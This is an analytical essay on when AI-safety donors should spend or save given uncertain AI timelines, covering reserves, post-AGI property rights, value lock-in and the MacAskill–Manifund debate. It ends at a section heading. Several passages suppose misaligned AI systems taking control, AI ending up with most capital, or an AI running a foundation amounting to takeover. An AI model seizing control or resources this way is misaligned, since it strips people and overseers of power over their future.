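The leverage money would have under each timeline has to be weighted by the probability of that timeline. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Toby Ord argues for spreading that probability over a wide range of dates. Well-informed people from different fields disagree about when AI will transform the world, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. Many of the experts also have broad distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but the distribution Ord cites gives a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Anyone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of his probability.

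Ord argues that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive doesn't justify picking whichever date suits us. Nor can we wait for the uncertainty to resolve, because it probably won't until AGI is about to arrive. He wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for an early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against it, though he admits that it is hard to know what everybody is working on.

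Today's plans may not suit a later arrival of transformative AI, because circumstances may have changed by then. If it comes in 2028, Ord expects much the same companies and politicians to be in charge. By 2035, a financial crash might have removed some of the leading companies, China might be ahead in chips, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want from AI regulation. A donor can redirect saved money when the situation changes, whereas many grants are less flexible, and a programme built around one company's present leadership may have no use in 2035.

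Ord also guesses that when someone's best option, ignoring AI, is a project that takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can remain the best even after a large discount.

Ord's appeal to expert disagreement is less persuasive to someone with evidence that other experts lack, such as an employee who can see what an AI company's unreleased models do. A broad distribution can also be heavily weighted towards early dates. Someone could put half her probability on AGI arriving within five years, spread the rest over a century, and agree with everything Ord says about humility while spending much faster than he would.

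### Planning only for the dates that matter most

Some people go further than hedging and plan as if AGI will come at the date when they could do the most good. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI comes within five years. A dollar spent preparing for an early arrival does 3 units of good if AGI comes early and nothing if it comes late. A dollar saved for a late arrival does 1 unit of good if AGI comes late, after allowing for investment growth, and nothing if it comes early. The expected good is 0.9 units for the dollar spent and 0.7 for the dollar saved. If she has $1 million, which is little compared with the total spending in a large field, she should put all of it into preparing for an early arrival, even though she thinks a late one is more likely.

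A foundation that supplies most of the field's money shouldn't copy her. If its returns are logarithmic, it should divide its money between early and late arrival in the ratio 0.9 to 0.7, which leaves 44% for late arrival. If it considered only the probabilities, it would keep 70% for that case. High leverage is a good reason to move money towards early dates, but a large funder who moves all of it neglects the futures they think most likely.

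The small donor's choice is also sensitive to her estimate of leverage. If a dollar did 2 units of good in the early case instead of 3, its expected value would be 0.6 and she should save everything. Few people can estimate leverage that precisely. Leverage also depends on what other donors do. If many of them follow the same reasoning and prepare for 2028, each extra dollar does less good there, and preparing for the neglected later dates becomes better value. Planning for a single date makes the most sense for a donor who controls a small share of the money, has checked what others are funding, and would make the same choice if her estimate of leverage were off by half.

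Some work is useful whether AGI arrives soon or later. Forethought points out that research aimed at short timelines builds up a group of people who can turn to other problems if AGI takes longer. Outreach to high-school students and support for junior politicians depend much more on AGI arriving late. But students and politicians need years to gain influence, so a donor who waits until 2035 to help them may be too late. A good plan for long timelines therefore includes some spending now as well as a reserve.

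### How large a reserve, and in what

In the example with five dates, a dollar kept until the start of year 13 is useful only if AGI is 25 years away, so S is 0.2. At a 5% return, G is 1.8 after twelve years. G × S is therefore 0.36, and keeping the dollar is as good as spending it today only if H is about 2.8. This assumes that AGI makes money useless, which MacAskill disputes in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*.

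Donors with a salary may need less of a reserve than Dickens does. If AGI comes late, they will probably still be earning and can give from that income. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), Jeff Kaufman plans to keep drawing down his household's non-retirement savings to give more during what he considers a critical period, and to stop paying into retirement accounts. He wouldn't give so much that the family would be destitute if he were wrong about AI. A foundation without new income, however, has to keep money back if it wants to fund anything in the 2040s.

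H could reach 2.8 if AI progress disappoints and other donors lose their money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. The OpenAI Foundation and employees of these companies are important sources of money for AI safety, and Chen suspects that other large funders also have much of their wealth tied to AI. A crash could leave good organisations without support, which would make an independent reserve unusually valuable. However, another commenter suggested that funding might be worth much less after a crash, presumably because the danger would be further away.

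AI shares are a poor main holding for a reserve meant for long timelines, because they are likely to do worst in those futures. A broad share index may not be safe enough either. Some Anthropic employees believe a slowdown in AI would drag down the whole economy. Inflation-linked government bonds would hold up better but grow more slowly. At 2.5% a year, G is only 1.34 after twelve years, so H would have to be about 3.7 to justify keeping the dollar.

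## Whether savings keep their value and their influence after AGI

Cook and Corlouer's model treats money as worthless once AGI arrives, while Dickens's 2021 model assumes the donor can still use whatever she has left. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on who holds power after AGI, whether they respect property, and what money can still change.

### Four ways in which savings can fail

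Everyone could die, in which case S, the chance that the money is still usable, is zero.

People could survive a takeover by AI systems or a small group of humans. The donor's shares might still be recorded, but whoever holds power would have little reason to honour them.

A government could seize or redistribute some or all of a donor's savings. For a small donor in a large field, losing half her money for certain is as bad in expectation as a 50% chance of losing all of it. The harm also depends on her aims. If she was saving to help poor people and a new government gives everyone a generous share of a far richer economy, she loses her money, but the people she meant to help no longer need it. If she wanted to fund something that few other people care about, nothing offsets her loss of influence.

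Finally, the money could survive but change nothing that matters. It might buy a longer life or a bigger house while other people, or AI systems, make all the important decisions. In this case S is 1 and H is close to zero.

The effects of these dangers compound. Suppose there is a 20% chance that everyone dies. If they survive, there is a 25% chance that somebody takes control and ignores old property claims. If neither happens, taxes take 30% of the donor's savings. In expectation she keeps 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7, or 42%, of her savings. If H is 1, they would have to grow 2.4-fold to make up for this. Holding assets in several countries, the usual protection against expropriation, would help only with the taxes.

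### How somebody could lock in their values

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define lock-in as happening when an important feature of the long-run future goes from being uncertain to having only a few likely outcomes. Human extinction would count, and so would a world in which every powerful actor holds values from a narrow range and is very unlikely to adopt values outside it.

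An institution would first have to preserve its values. Written texts do this badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understands its goals and consult it about new cases. It could keep many copies and correct damage by majority vote. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of eleven about 0.03%. Keeping the copies in different places would prevent a local disaster from destroying them all.

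The institution would also have to enforce its values. Past rulers needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders or join a coup. AGI systems could replace them all, provided their makers can align the systems, meaning get them to pursue the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues think this is easier than the alignment problem AI companies face. Human-level systems would be enough, and a dominant institution could test them for as long as it liked, because it could stop anyone else from using faster but less reliable ones.

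The institution could even assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, $10 an hour was enough to rent eight chips that together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain, and the price of computing had been falling by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Much less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

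Keeping the values stable is harder, because AI systems that keep learning might change their goals. For an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system, describe the situation differently to each, and compare their answers. It could also regularly reset the systems that do everyday work. A very cautious institution could ban any line of philosophical thought that made its systems doubt their purpose.

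History gives little reason to hope that such a regime would soon collapse. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Communist policies changed when leaders died, but AI systems need not age. However, ageing may matter less than it seems, as an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without it.

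Several things could still prevent a lock-in of human values. If nobody solves alignment, misaligned AI systems will probably rule instead, leaving human donors little influence over the future. Perhaps no country or alliance will become dominant, or people will refuse to build something they could never undo. An alien civilisation could overthrow an institution that had locked in its values, but probably not for billions of years. Institutions that keep thinking hard about ethics might also all reach similar conclusions, and then only those that stopped thinking could lock in different values.

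Finnveden and colleagues are confident about preserving information and resisting outside threats, but less confident about keeping AI systems faithful. They argue mainly that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. One reason to expect it eventually is that small yearly chances add up. At 0.1% a year, the chance of lock-in within a thousand years is 63%. But little follows from this about the years just after AGI, which matter most to a donor deciding when to spend. An institution might first make itself stable for a few decades, then become more stable over centuries. The donor's influence would then fade gradually instead of ending on a single date.

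### Whether lock-in cancels ownership or fixes it

If one group defeats all the others and locks in its own values, existing property claims probably stop mattering. But lock-in could also come from a bargain, in which people with different values jointly design AI systems that serve a compromise among them and have the power to enforce it. If each party's bargaining power depended on its wealth, savings held at that moment would give their owners a permanent share of the future.

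A donor with $1 million would have a tiny share, about one part in 500 million if the world's wealth is about $500 trillion. That share of a civilisation spread over many galaxies could still be an enormous amount of resources, and she could use it for her own projects for as long as the bargain lasted. But she would have almost no say over what everybody else did with the rest, which matters a great deal if her aim is to prevent something terrible from happening anywhere.

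A society could also lock in its procedures without locking in its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Money would then give its owners influence only if the rules let them spend it on persuading others.

In all these cases, timing matters as much as ownership. A donor who still has her savings when the powerful negotiate may be able to affect the terms, but once they have agreed, she can spend the money only in ways the terms allow.

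### The case that capital will matter more

L Rudolf L thinks money will be more effective at buying results after AGI than ever before. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, he uses "capital" to mean factories, data centres and software, as well as the money that can pay for them. He first argues that talent is hard to buy today, because investors struggle to recognise it in fields they don't know, there isn't much of it, and gifted people often care more about their own projects than about pay. For example, the Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley to building an aeroplane even though he had far more money to spend.

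AI could remove all three obstacles. Once somebody has built an AI system that does brilliant research, anyone who can pay for the chips can run copies of it. The copies will work on whatever the buyer chooses, and investors won't have to search for the one gifted person in a field.

People without capital would lose influence at the same time. Modern states need educated workers, and strikes or military revolts can threaten governments. If AI does the work and the fighting, states have less reason to look after their citizens. L Rudolf L also doubts that governments will equalise wealth. He relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. His best case is a much richer, more unequal and more static version of Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change society.

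He doesn't conclude that people should build up savings. He says he would be sad if a reader took a job in quantitative finance because of the essay, since he thinks the present is a last great opportunity for human ambition. This matters for donors too, because a dollar spent today can pay a person whose work still affects politics and research. Nobody will be able to buy that influence later if human work no longer matters.

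His argument also applies better to some goals than to others. If a dollar buys a hundred times as much research after AGI, a donor who wants to cure a disease benefits greatly, unless others have already paid for the cure. A donor who wants to win a political argument benefits much less, because her opponents' dollars also buy a hundred times as much.

### Whether patient savers would own almost everything

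Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask who would own this more powerful capital. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth becomes ever more concentrated because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them, so extra capital has tended to lower its own returns and raise wages. Capital owners' share of national income has mostly stayed between 20 and 40%.

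If robots can use the extra hammers, capital remains useful as it accumulates, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100%. Small differences in patience then have large effects. Suppose two foundations start with equal wealth and each earn 30% a year, but one spends 5% of its capital each year and the other spends 10%. After 50 years, the slower spender is nearly eight times as rich.

Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to end up with people who start out very rich, save most of their income, and find ways to stop themselves and their heirs from spending it. These people must also take roughly the amount of risk that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. Charitable trusts that commit to spending slowly would also gain. American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets a year, but this would hardly limit their growth if returns were many times higher.

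This helps a large patient foundation much more than a donor with $1 million. Private companies hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000, and small investors can't buy shares in most of them. If the largest owners earned 32% a year and a small fund earned 30%, the fund's wealth relative to theirs would fall by more than half in 50 years, even if the fund spent nothing.

Governments could also stop the process. Trammell and Patel say that high, progressive and preferably worldwide taxes on capital are essentially the only way to limit inequality. They think redistribution could become politically easier as long as democracy lasts, because the state would no longer need to reward hard work. But higher returns could let owners move their capital abroad faster. If returns are 5% a year, an investor who sends all her new investment to a country with lower taxes needs around a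 decade to have twice as much there as in the higher-tax country, compared with less than a year if returns are 100%. Trammell and Patel also discuss making rich individuals spend a minimum share of their wealth, which would remove the advantage of patience.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) doubts that accumulation alone would reduce workers' share of income to almost nothing. For that to happen, the return on capital would always have to exceed depreciation plus the return that savers demand for waiting, which he considers an extreme assumption. If the return fell below that level, people would stop adding capital and workers would keep part of the income. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* replies that labour's share falls towards zero in every canonical model if automation is advanced enough. Even on Albrecht's view, the most patient savers would probably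 benefit, because they accept the lowest returns and would go on accumulating after others had stopped.

### Owners without power

Some people expect today's owners to lose their wealth however much they save. One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay thinks that AI systems, not the heirs of today's rich, will end up with the capital. Fast technological change creates new kinds of assets, so an investor can't protect herself by buying a little of everything that exists today. AI systems would also know far better than she would which new assets are valuable. Humans' share of wealth could therefore shrink to almost nothing even if nobody broke the law.

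Property also depends on courts, police and soldiers. If AI systems do this work, owners depend on whoever controls those systems. Owners must be able to prove what they own too, which could become harder if anyone can easily forge records, voices and video.

Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because they could still cause destruction, for instance with engineered viruses. The same reader answers that viruses kill people but don't threaten a state run by machines, and that a government that feared such attacks would also have a reason to want fewer free people around. The reader's argument seems stronger, because a government that doesn't need people has little reason to give in to a threat that would mainly kill people.

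The evidence from *The Great Leveler* is less comforting to owners than L Rudolf L makes it sound. It suggests that voters seldom choose to level wealth, but also that wars and revolutions do level it, and AGI might cause either. A new regime might also give every person an equal share, however many shares in AI companies they held before. People who say that money won't matter after AGI often have this in mind. They mean that saving for that period is a bad plan because the money would have done more good beforehand, not that prices won't exist.

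### What a race for AI wealth would do to interest rates

If households expected AGI to reward whoever was rich when it arrived, they would start competing for wealth now. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models this competition. In his model, transformative AI arrives at an unknown date, raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year, and takes over all human work at once. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the pay for it, 64% of all income, now goes to whoever controls the AI. Relative to the average household, household i controls

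**lᵢ = kᵢ^λ / (the average of k^λ over all households)**

units of AI labour. k is a household's capital when the AI arrives, and λ describes how strongly wealth affects the outcome. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount. If λ is 1, a household with twice as much capital gets twice as much AI labour, and if λ is 2, it gets four times as much.

When λ is positive, a household that lends money gives up capital that would have brought it a claim on AI labour, so it demands more interest. One-year interest rates are about 3% if λ is 0 and between 10% and 16% if λ is 1. The 10% figure uses AI timelines based on the forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, and the 16% figure uses Metaculus forecasts, which put more probability on the next few years.

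The race to save is partly self-defeating because every household saves more for the same reason, so none gets ahead of the others and all consume less in the meantime. As households add machines, the return on each one falls, but interest rates remain high because owning capital still brings a claim on future AI labour.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. Households in the model initially save about 80% of everything the economy produces, which no real population would do. They all share the same AI timeline, and none expects extinction, which would be a reason to save less. The model has households compete for a fixed amount of AI labour, although in reality they could build more. One reader objected that saving isn't simply wasteful, because it pays for data centres and may bring the benefits of AI sooner. Maresca shows convincingly that a race for wealth could raise rates, but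 not that they would reach 10 to 16%.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish had already studied interest rates without such a race. They considered two outcomes, explosive growth and existential catastrophe. For steady growth, the standard relation behind their argument is

**r ≈ ρ + ηg**

r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and η describes how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable. With Maresca's values of 1% for ρ and 1 for η, r is about 3% at ordinary growth and about 31% if consumption grows by 30% a year. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either, so a fear of catastrophe also raises rates.

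This effect appears mainly in long-term rates, because most one-year loans will end before growth takes off. In the race model, thirty-year rates are between 5.7% and 7.2% when λ is 0 and above 12% when λ is 1.

In 2025, thirty-year inflation-linked US bonds had a real return of about 2.5%, less than half the lowest of these figures. Either most investors didn't expect explosive growth or extinction, or they don't respond to such expectations the way people do in the models. The low rate is weak evidence against short timelines, since investors may be wrong and those bonds predate the latest forecasts. It is better evidence that the public hadn't yet started racing to own capital before AGI.

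If investors came to expect AGI soon, savers could lose money well before it arrived. A bond that pays everything at the end of thirty years would lose about 60% of its value if its yield rose from 2.5% to 5.7%. A donor who keeps a reserve in inflation-linked bonds could avoid most of this loss by choosing bonds that mature within a few years. Trammell and Patel, citing Chow and his colleagues, warn that share prices may fall too, even if companies pay higher dividends, because higher interest rates make future dividends worth less today. A fall in share prices would matter to a donor who plans to sell shares and spend the money before AGI.

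### What a saved dollar might be worth

A donor can at least compare the outcomes, even if she has no reliable way to assign probabilities to them.

| After AGI | The owner's position | What a saved dollar is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Nobody is left to own anything | Nothing |
| Misaligned AI systems take control | They have no need to respect her property | Probably nothing |
| A small group takes control | She depends on the group's goodwill | Little or nothing, unless she is an ally |
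| Governments redistribute most wealth | She keeps about as much as anyone else | Little for unusual aims, though others may now pay for popular ones |
| A bargain locks in shares based on wealth | She keeps a tiny, permanent share | Possibly a great deal for her own projects, but almost no influence over the rest |
| Property survives and society can still change | She can buy large amounts of AI labour | Much more research than today, but no advantage over other owners |
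| AI stalls before it replaces most human work | Ordinary property law continues | About as much as donors assumed before they worried about AGI |

An unlikely future can still justify saving if money would do enough good in it. Suppose a donor counts only the good her savings would do in a future where property survives and society can still change. If a dollar saved today, with investment growth, would do twenty times as much good in that future as a dollar spent now, she should save as long as that future is more than 5% likely.

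## The proposal to save until the intelligence explosion

Patient philanthropists usually plan over decades or centuries, but in July 2026 William MacAskill suggested waiting only a few years. He thinks large donors should invest most of their money now and spend it during the intelligence explosion. They would need to keep their property only until then. He made the case on a Forethought podcast with his colleague Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance and how people might use it to seize power. They presented it as early-stage research.

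### Why money might do more good during the explosion

MacAskill thinks a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect her investments to grow perhaps 10- to 100-fold, and that the market doesn't seem to have priced this in. If G is 10, saving passes the G × S × H test whenever S × H is above 0.1. For example, saving would pass even if the donor had a 50% chance of losing everything and expected each later dollar to do only a quarter as much good as one spent today, because S × H would be 0.125.

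These would be extraordinary returns. Money has to grow by 115% a year to increase tenfold in three years. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in late 2026, so someone who bought shares then would make a tenfold gain only if the company reached $15 trillion. A hundredfold gain would take $150 trillion, about 30% of the world's present wealth. An intelligence explosion might make the world rich enough for that, but a donor can't count on it.

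MacAskill also rejects the idea that donors must spend their money before AGI arrives. Today, if a charity with ten good researchers gets a hundred times as much money, it still has to find, train and manage another 990 to grow to a thousand. Once AI systems can fully replace human workers, the charity could rent more copies of them, and hiring would no longer limit how fast it grows.

Research and expert advice would also become cheap compared with things that AI can't easily produce more of. MacAskill thinks the patent system would stop making sense, presumably because a twenty-year monopoly is far too long if decades of invention happen in a year. Large institutions would adjust slowly, and he expects a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster. These donors could use AI to research biodefence, computer security, or neglected theoretical subjects such as population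 ethics. They could also try to keep superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice from being limited to a small elite.

The bargains depend on AI companies being willing to sell AI labour. AI labour requires computing power, and a company might keep most of its chips for its own research in the months when that labour is most valuable. Donors would then find little AI labour to buy, even with plenty of money.

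### MacAskill's own doubts

MacAskill and Davidson raise several objections themselves. One is that a donor's values may drift while she waits. Surveys of effective altruists found that about a tenth lose interest each year, and at that rate about 27% of donors would lose interest within three years. A tenfold return would easily make up for that, although people who become billionaires in the meantime may change more than the people surveyed did. One remedy they discuss is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation whose constitution fixes its purpose, but then the donor can't correct the constitution if it turns out to suit the new world badly.

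New money could crowd out a donor who saves, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities for charity. Spending too much could attract grifters or distort the field. MacAskill also worries that the argument might fail if donors can learn to give well on a large scale only by trying things in the real world, one after another. For example, AI researchers could quickly read every study of a vaccine, but they would still have to wait to see whether the people who received it stayed healthy.

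He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors because a single good organisation can use all their money, so they don't need AI labour to remove the hiring limit.

### Five per cent or half

The best-known reply is Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from August 2026. Forethought had shown Manifund and a few others a draft in which MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30 to 50%. The reply doesn't include the calculation behind MacAskill's 5%, so it is hard to tell which of his assumptions matters most.

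For a donor with $10 billion, 5% is $500 million, or about $150 million a year from August 2026 to the end of 2029. Manifund's range is $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion a year. Both sides want the donor to spend some of the money now and keep at least half for later.

Part of the disagreement is about how much good work donors could fund today. MacAskill puts the present opportunities at perhaps "hundreds of millions per year". At 5%, three or four donors of this size could pay for all of them. Manifund thinks there is room for much more, and points to elections. It expects $20 billion of spending on the 2026 US elections alone, and considers it extremely valuable to have wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion. But total election spending is weak evidence of what an extra dollar achieves, and much of it cancels out because opponents spend too. American charitable foundations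 also can't pay for candidates' campaigns, so money already in a foundation can't be used this way.

### Whether impact follows a donor's share

Manifund's main argument is that the total amount of giving will grow even faster than investments in AI. People who expect an intelligence explosion mostly own AI shares already, and many of them have promised to donate but can't yet sell. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and be half of all philanthropic funding. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, she has $10 billion. By then, donors who would have been giving $100 billion a year from their AI shares have also seen their wealth grow tenfold, and they give $1 trillion a year. Her share is

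**now: 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%**

**later: 10 / (10 + 1,000) = 1%**

If her impact is proportional to her share, she does about fifty times as much good by giving now. Her share falls because so many other people start giving. The tenfold return doesn't affect her share, because everyone's money grows by the same factor.

However, the two totals seem to cover different things. Americans alone give hundreds of billions of dollars to charity each year, so $1 billion can be half of all funding only in a small field such as AI safety. The $100 billion a year is everything AI-linked donors might give, and some of that will go to global health, animal welfare or universities. If 1% of the later trillion went to the donor's own field, that would be $10 billion, and she would again provide half of the field's funding. By this rule, she would do equally well giving now or later.

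The $100 billion is also at the high end. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If that grew tenfold and a tenth of it went to the donor's field, the donor would provide 21% of the field's funding. Giving now would still be better, but only by a little over a factor of two.

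The rule that impact follows share is a strong assumption. It implies that philanthropy as a whole does the same amount of good however much money it has, so $2 billion this year achieves as much as $1.01 trillion later. A less extreme approach lets total good rise with total spending, with γ describing how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. The table keeps Manifund's amounts and assumes that opportunities are otherwise equally good in both periods.

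| γ | Good done by $1 billion now, compared with $10 billion later |
|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic returns) | 70 times as much |
| 0.7 | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2.6 times as much |
| 0.3 | 0.7 times as much |
| 0 (no diminishing returns) | 0.1 times as much |

Waiting is better when γ is below about 0.35. Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 for research spending corresponds to a γ of 0.7. At a γ of 0.7, projects would have to be about ten times as good during the explosion, for the same total spending, to justify waiting.

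MacAskill would answer that returns diminish quickly today because good people are scarce, and that AI labour will change this. The thousandth copy of an AI researcher is as capable as the first. It may have less valuable work to do, since earlier copies will have taken the most promising questions, but returns could fall much more slowly than with human researchers. So the crowding argument is strong if later donors share her priorities and returns to extra money still diminish quickly, but if either condition fails, fifty to one is far too high.

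Her choice also depends on what the other donors do. If all the donors with AI shares took MacAskill's advice, hardly anyone would fund work before the intelligence explosion, and a dollar given early would be even more valuable than in Manifund's example.

### Whether the money would come too late

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible to make it go well. He called MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a passage that a commenter quoted under Carol N's (2026) Effective Altruism Forum post sharing Manifund's reply. He thinks saved money will do far less good because, by the time it is spent, people will either be dead or have already lost, or they will be winning, with plenty of funding and no important decisions left to influence. He accepts that people may hedge across possible futures and save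 for their own use.

MacAskill's plan needs a period between these two outcomes, when AI labour is already cheap and useful but the outcome is still unsettled. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 40% chance that her savings will be useless because the world has already lost, a 50% chance that funding will be abundant and a dollar will do only 2% as much good as today, and a 10% chance of a period in which a dollar does as much good as it does now. S × H is then 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.11. If her money has grown tenfold by the time she can use it, multiplying by G gives 1.1, and saving is slightly better. If it has only tripled, the result is 0.33 and she should spend now.

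So even someone who mostly agrees with Mowshowitz might save if she believed in the tenfold return, but she would have to act within the right few months. If the explosion takes a year and a half, a foundation that needs six months to approve a large grant will lose a third of that time.

On the podcast, MacAskill suggested that a donor could have an aligned AI run her foundation. Manifund objects that giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting it take over, and would rather spend the money while humans still have some power. If donors can trust an AI to run a foundation, much of the alignment problem has already been solved without their money. Otherwise, cheap AI labour is dangerous to use for the most sensitive work. Donors could still use it for research that people can check, such as software security, so the objection limits what their savings could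 buy but doesn't make them useless.

### Buying AI shares in order to give

A donor who wants a tenfold return will probably need to own AI companies or their suppliers. One commenter at Manifund, who owns as many such shares as possible, still objected to treating their growth as known in advance, arguing that more people would buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia if it were obvious that they would keep multiplying in value. Another commenter replied that fairly obvious AI investments had beaten the wider market by a large margin in the past couple of years. But MacAskill's argument depends on the next few years being just as good.

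These investments can also change sharply in value. Jensen Huang's family foundation holds about 59 million Nvidia shares. In Mint's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Comeback Triggers $2 Billion Windfall*, their value rises by $2.3 billion in a day, to about $9.7 billion, after Nvidia reinstates him as chief executive. A foundation that had to sell those shares the day before would have received almost a quarter less.

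Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI speeds up the problem the donor wants to solve. How much depends on what she buys. If she buys Anthropic shares on the stock market, her money goes to the previous owner, and the company benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. If she buys new shares from a company, her money funds its growth directly. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it earns between 2026 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. A donor who put $1 billion into new OpenAI shares would cover about 0.4% of that gap, although another investor would probably have bought them if she hadn't.

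She should subtract this harm from the value of saving. In the example above, saving was worth 1.1 times as much as spending. That advantage would disappear if each dollar she invested did harm equal to a tenth of the good done by a dollar of direct work. If saving were worth ten times as much as spending, the same harm would hardly matter.

Owning AI shares may also affect her judgement, since she profits when the companies grow quickly and may lose money if governments slow them down. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit personally, KSL reports. But the nonprofit still has more to give if Anthropic does well. The Navigation Fund, which supports scientific research and work on digital sentience, gets part of its money from renting out AI chips, according to Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire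 Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). Its funding is linked more directly to AI progress because the donors supply computing power.

### Survival and the quality of the future

Ten days after posting the reply, Carol N suggested why MacAskill and Mowshowitz disagree so much. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. He therefore considers it more valuable to aim for the best futures than to reduce the risk of extinction. In his *Better Futures* series, he asks whether people should aim for flourishing over mere survival.

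Suppose that, in the formulas for takeover and trajectory impact, the chance of avoiding a takeover (P) is 80%, and the value of the future without one (V) is 0.1 on a scale where the best possible future is 1. Raising P by one percentage point then adds 0.001 to the expected value of the future, while raising V by 0.01 adds 0.008, eight times as much. If V is already 0.8, both changes add 0.008. Someone who expects a nearly ideal future without a takeover therefore has much more reason to focus on preventing one than someone who expects V to be low.

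This still doesn't settle when to give. Carol N thinks how to improve the future may become clearer once the intelligence explosion has begun. That is plausible for questions that depend on details nobody knows yet, such as how to share out new resources. But if a small group can seize power early in the explosion, work to prevent that has to start before the explosion, even though it improves V and not P. Conversely, a donor who cares only about survival might save if she expected AI researchers to make safety work much cheaper before the greatest danger arrived.

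Extinction risk matters on MacAskill's view too, because it lowers S. Denkenberger, the commenter who quoted Mowshowitz, noted that MacAskill hardly discusses risk in the podcast. If a donor has a 95% chance of losing everything and a 5% chance of ending up with ten times their savings, the expected value is only half of what they saved.

### Spending that prepares for later spending

MacAskill wants donors to keep spending before the intelligence explosion. Besides making ordinary donations and investments, he says, they can spend now on things that will let them give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. He thinks this third option will often be the best. It could include training grantmakers, setting up organisations that could grow quickly, or testing how well AI systems do charitable research.

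It also fits MacAskill's earlier work with Fin Moorhouse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argued that people can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems and should begin preparing now. If a task can't be left to those systems, it is a mistake to save the money for it until later.

Manifund mostly agrees but thinks this kind of spending is hard to tell apart from ordinary donations. A grant to a young organisation pays for useful work this year and also gives the organisation time to find out what to do, build trust among its staff and gain a reputation. The donor can look back at what worked and choose better next time. Manifund doubts that people do well when they move quickly from small donations to huge ones, and names MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of such a jump. She gave more than $19 billion to about 2,000 organisations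 in five years, an average of about $9.5 million each, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Γουόρεν Μπάφετ* (2026). Manifund offers no evidence that these grants did badly, so her example shows only that giving this fast is possible.

Practice might be valuable if grantmakers can only increase their giving gradually. Suppose the intelligence explosion comes in 2029, and a grantmaker can at most double its giving each year without wasting much of the money. If it gives $10 million in 2026, it can give only $80 million in 2029, even if it has $10 billion in the bank. If it gives $100 million in 2026, it can give $800 million in 2029. The extra $90 million in 2026 lets it give another $720 million in 2029. This benefit disappears if AI labour removes the limit altogether, but MacAskill says he isn't sure that it will.

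Some preparations take a long time. Denkenberger mentions growing plants under nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories, and thinks such work should come well before AGI because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will be much higher close to it. Plants still need a season to grow, so if AGI is two years away, this work has to begin almost immediately, whatever the returns on AI shares.

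The third use of money narrows the gap between 5% and 30 to 50% but probably doesn't close it. Training a few dozen grantmakers and starting new organisations might take hundreds of millions of dollars over three years. For a donor with $10 billion, that would use up most of MacAskill's 5%. Spending $3 billion to $5 billion in that time requires many projects that are good in their own right.

### How fast AI-linked donors are giving

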